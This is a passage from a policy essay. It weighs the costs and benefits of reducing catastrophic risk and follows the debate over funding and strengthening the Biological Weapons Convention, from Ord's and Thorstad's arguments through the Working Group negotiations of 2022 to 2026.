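They then list measures that would reduce the risk and put the cost at less than $400 billion over a decade. The items they price come to $319.6 billion:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
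| A national network to detect new pathogens in water and sewage | $122.4 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

On the benefit side, they assume that the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per death prevented, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7 per cent a year for ten years, as though all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, and get $646 billion. This exceeds the costs by more than half, even though it counts only American lives. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, and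 less cautious assumptions about the rest, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 points. Nobody has measured this effect, and Shulman and Thornley defend the figure as a modest one that the package would plausibly reach. On their cautious assumptions, the package is worth $400 billion only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Ord's probabilities are also personal judgements, and a reader who thinks they are far too high will doubt that there is so much risk to remove.

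Their argument about pandemics avoids both problems. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost. This is the strongest evidence of underspending in the debate, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of human extinction or an assumption about how neglected the field is.

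The Convention accounts for $0.8 billion of the package, a quarter of 1 per cent of the priced total, even with Ord's proposal to raise its budget to $80 million a year, about 38 times its present size. At the cautious valuation, the United States would gain from paying the whole $0.8 billion itself if the money lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 800,000. A larger staff would easily achieve that if it could help to expose or deter even one serious weapons programme. But Shulman and Thornley pair the bigger budget with a power to investigate suspected breaches, which only the member states can grant.

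## Whether money is what the treaty lacks: the dispute and the reform talks to 2026

### What $80 million buys for chemical weapons

Ord proposed raising the Convention's budget from $1.4 million to $80 million, hiring more staff and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches. These changes would bring it into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Epistemics* quotes the passage, in which Ord lists the proposal among "smaller changes" that "offer a large amount of security for their cost".

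The $80 million is roughly what the OPCW spent each year when Ord was writing. OPCW (2025) puts the organisation's 2026 budget at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million (40 per cent) for verification. Most of the rest pays for administration and help to member states. States declare the plants that make or use chemicals of concern, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The budget provides for 210 inspections of industrial sites in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The organisation has about 500 staff and a laboratory near The Hague, and laboratories in member states analyse samples for it. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection on another member's territory, though none did so in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

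The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a closer comparison for the Biological Weapons Convention than a restaurant is. Both treaties ban a whole class of weapon, have nearly every country as a member, and are funded by assessed contributions from member states. The OPCW's budget also gives some idea of what the Biological Weapons Convention could do with more money. By NTI's figures, the OPCW's 2025 budget was about $94 million, 45 times the Biological Weapons Convention's.

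Even so, the same budget might buy less assurance about biological weapons. NTI points out that biotechnology is used in much of the economy, and that its peaceful and hostile uses are harder to separate than those of other technologies under arms control. A laboratory can also grow a small sample of a pathogen into a large stock within days or weeks, so the amount an inspector finds is weaker evidence than it would be for nerve gas.

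The BWC Implementation Support Unit also could not make much use of $80 million under its present mandate. It could do more of its existing work, some of which can be improved with modest spending. In 2024 the unit introduced a new electronic platform for the yearly information exchanges, and a record 113 states then submitted reports. But a larger budget would not give the unit authority to check those reports.

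### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad objected in May 2023 that writers were using the Convention to make a hard political task look like a cheap fix. He argued in *Epistemics* that the treaty's weakness is well known and remains despite persistent efforts to correct it. In his view, those efforts failed because governments had reasons to resist, not because nobody would provide a few million dollars.

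Industrialised countries worry about inspections because their drug companies fear revealing trade secrets and their armed forces fear revealing plans and capabilities. Some of these governments, especially that of the United States, are also reluctant to let a treaty restrict their own activities. Thorstad cites Ambassador Donald Mahley's 2001 explanation of why the United States could not accept stronger verification.

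Smaller states fear that others will brand them as rogues, and that punitive inspections will lead to sanctions or war. Thorstad gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified largely by claiming that Iraq was stockpiling chemical and biological weapons. It afterwards found no serious evidence of a programme. Ord mentions that Iraq was caught in breach after the first Gulf War, and Thorstad criticises him for leaving out the later war.

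Iraq is also an argument for having inspectors. UN inspectors helped to expose its real biological weapons programme in 1995. Inspectors returned in late 2002. They had found no stockpiles by the time the invasion began, and their chief had said they needed months more. The United States relied on its own intelligence and did not wait. A small state could reasonably conclude that inspectors will not protect it from a determined great power, but the inspections did not produce the false claim about Iraq's weapons.

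### The reply open to Ord

Ord can answer part of the objection, because he notes the lack of verification himself and asks for a new power as well as more money. Thorstad describes the advice as "just give more money" to the treaty's enforcers, which is fair to some later uses of the comparison but not to Ord's own proposal.

The sum would also be trivial for governments. A country whose share of the 2017 budget was $1,000 would pay about $72,000 towards a budget of $80 million. The United States, paying 22 per cent, would owe about $18 million.

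Calling the proposal a "smaller change" is harder to defend. Ord gives its price but says little about the chance that almost 190 governments, any of which can block a decision, would agree to it. Thorstad accepts that strengthening the Convention may be worthwhile, but he wants readers to raise their estimate of the cost, lower their estimate of the chance of success, and count the harm that stronger enforcement might do. The negotiations that began after the 2022 Review Conference are the best available evidence on the proposal's chances.

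### What governments agreed in 2022

The conference added a fourth post to the unit, but only for 2023 to 2027. It also created a Working Group, open to every member state, to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The conference gave the group until 2026, required consensus, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the mandate reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Compliance and verification was one of the group's seven topics.

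Two others were scientific developments and international assistance, and the conference wanted a permanent mechanism for each. The scientific mechanism would advise governments on new technologies. The assistance mechanism would help countries use biology for peaceful purposes, as Article X of the treaty requires. According to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), written for BWPP, the promise of an assistance mechanism was key to reaching consensus in 2022. Countries that want better access to biotechnology therefore have a reason to hold out for that mechanism, and negotiators have treated the two as a pair.

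In 2024 many states backed a plan to adopt both at a Special Conference in 2025, without waiting for agreement on everything else. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the December 2024 session by interpreting the group's mandate differently. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a working paper, but the conference could not have decided anything without consensus.

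### How much a stronger treaty would cost

At the same session the United States proposed an organisation to run a strengthened Convention, which would cost about half as much as the OPCW. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) gives the American figure for the OPCW as €82 million, so the new body would have cost about €41 million a year, around twenty times the Convention's budget. Its staff would have made "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and to each country's most secure laboratories. The United States rejected another delegation's suggestion that the visits should be voluntary.

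Other delegations welcomed the paper as a basis for discussion but had many questions about the visits. The Americans had argued that the organisation, like a car, needed all its parts. Sweden asked whether the Convention needed a Fiat Uno or a school bus, and both Sweden and Italy preferred the smaller option. Kazakhstan had its own plan for an International Agency for Biological Security. Russia said it could support such an agency if the agency reported to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but others insisted that it answer to the Convention's members. Cost clearly mattered to some governments, but governments also disagreed about what the organisation would do and who would control it.

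The chair's draft of October 2025 was much more modest. It would have made the fourth post permanent and added three more, bringing the unit to seven, to handle the extra work from the two mechanisms and other new tasks. It also proposed a new group on compliance and verification, with a provisional twenty days of meetings a year.

Based on the 2017 budget, a rough estimate is $2.1 million for seven staff, at about $300,000 a post, and $1.15 million for twenty days of meetings of the new group and three of the annual meeting, at about $50,000 a day. The total of about $3.3 million, which excludes the running costs of the two mechanisms, would be slightly more than the $3.0 million in sales of the average McDonald's restaurant worldwide in 2024, and about a twenty-fifth of what Ord proposed.

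| Arrangement | Cost a year | What its staff could check |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention now | $2.1 million | Nothing |
| Chair's draft, October 2025 | About $3.3 million, before the mechanisms' running costs | Nothing until states agree on verification |
| American proposal, December 2024 | About €41 million | Biodefence sites and the most secure laboratories, through compulsory visits |
| Ord's proposal | $80 million | Suspected breaches |
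| OPCW, 2026 | €82.9 million | Declared industrial sites, and other sites if a member demands it |

In this table, the bodies with verification powers have the large budgets. The negotiators have also been settling tasks before staff numbers. In February 2026 they agreed to expand the unit but left the number of posts blank, because they could not tell how many it needed until the rest of the text was finished. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports no comparable agreement that week on how verification should work.

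Money still matters once states agree on the tasks. The chair warned in December 2024 that without enough staff and funds "we will be setting the mechanisms up for failure". Money also affects who can take part in the talks. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August 2026. Some delegations had only one person available most of the time and could not follow several small groups meeting at once.

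### Where the talks stuck

By February 2026 governments had agreed that the next Review Conference, in 2027, should set up the new group on verification, but they disagreed about what it should consider. Some held that a verification system works only if every part is legally binding, while others wanted to add voluntary measures to a binding core. The United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, so that states would also have to show that they were sharing peaceful technology.

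The chair's draft reflects the fears that Thorstad describes. It requires any verification measure to respect national security and intellectual property, and investigations to protect "confidential proprietary rights". In August 2026 India asked for any verification arrangements to apply equally and without discrimination to all members.

Trade, however, was probably the most challenging issue before the group, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), which describes strongly held differences that go back decades. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge governments that refuse export licences for biological materials and equipment, and some regard economic sanctions as incompatible with Article X. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone to build a weapon. A larger budget would not settle this dispute,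 which neither Ord nor Thorstad discusses much.

Delegations even disagreed about whose money to accept. India recalled that the proposed assistance fund was originally to be financed by assessed contributions, and that negotiators had made it voluntary in search of consensus. The United States then objected in August to letting the fund take money from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, one of the Convention's main sources of voluntary money. Every other delegation that spoke in the full meeting favoured a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to give money of its own if the EU could not contribute.

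### The American proposal to use AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed a verification system for most of the time since 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged member states to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and to use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) was more sceptical, noting that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes and little substance.

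AI could help with some of the work, and NTI had suggested earlier that year using it to analyse openly available data for signs of violations. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images without anyone entering a laboratory, which might ease companies' worries about trade secrets. AI would do less to reassure a state that fears a false accusation, because that state would have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data. If the software found a suspicious pattern, someone with the right to visit the site would still have to check it.

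The American position in 2026 only partly supported the optimists. The United States helped draft the mandate for the new verification group, but it tried to narrow the group's scope in February and raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in August. A president's support makes agreement more likely, but Russia and Iran had also raised objections, and either could block the result.

### Unpaid shares and a stalled annual meeting

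Late payment has continued since 2022. At the December 2024 session, several delegations called on members to pay in full and on time, and CBW Events reported that the Working Capital Fund had eased but not solved the Convention's financial problems. The 2025 draft proposed a five-year budget, a 5 per cent contingency and a reserve large enough to cover a year's costs. It would also allow payment plans for states that had not paid their dues for three or more years in a row.

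The UN has also had a severe cash shortage in recent years. This does not directly reduce the unit's funding, which comes from the Convention's members, but late payment by those members is still a threat, as it was in 2017.

Investigative powers would not guarantee prompt payment. The OPCW has such powers, yet 32 of its members were in arrears in November 2025. It can cope better with late payments because it aims to keep €8 million to €9 million, about a tenth of its yearly budget, in its own working capital fund.

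Politics has also kept governments from discussing the Convention's finances. The annual meeting is supposed to manage the budget, but it has been unable to adopt its rules of procedure because Russia has objected to the way observers take part. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reported that members had not properly discussed the budget since the 2022 conference. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), 119 delegations took part in that December's meeting, which was planned for three days but closed on the first, after setting the dates for 2026.

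The same report names five officers and an intern from the unit, which has only four approved posts. Voluntary contributions probably pay for the fifth officer. This makes it more plausible that Ord's fourth employee was paid with project money.

### The deadline of December 2026

The Working Group missed its target of finishing in 2025. It had agreed about half of its draft report by that December and about three-quarters by the end of the February session. The August session began with delegations reopening paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and the chair ended the first day early. Small groups then made progress on scientific advice, the yearly information exchanges and the mandate for verification talks. The unit calculated that by the end of August delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally.

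That percentage overstates how close they were. No paragraph is binding until states accept the whole report, and they still disagreed over trade, the assistance fund, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal in December but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubted that governments would spend another four years on a similar process if the talks failed. He reported that some individual delegates were already wondering about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

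The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Convention lacked a permanent body to assess new science, a mechanism for international cooperation and a way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Working Group's draft could provide the first two if the 2027 Review Conference approved them. On verification, it offers only further negotiations. Under the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the following Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless states called a special one sooner. Even if the December talks succeed, the power to investigate that Ord proposed in 2020 is therefore likely to be years away.
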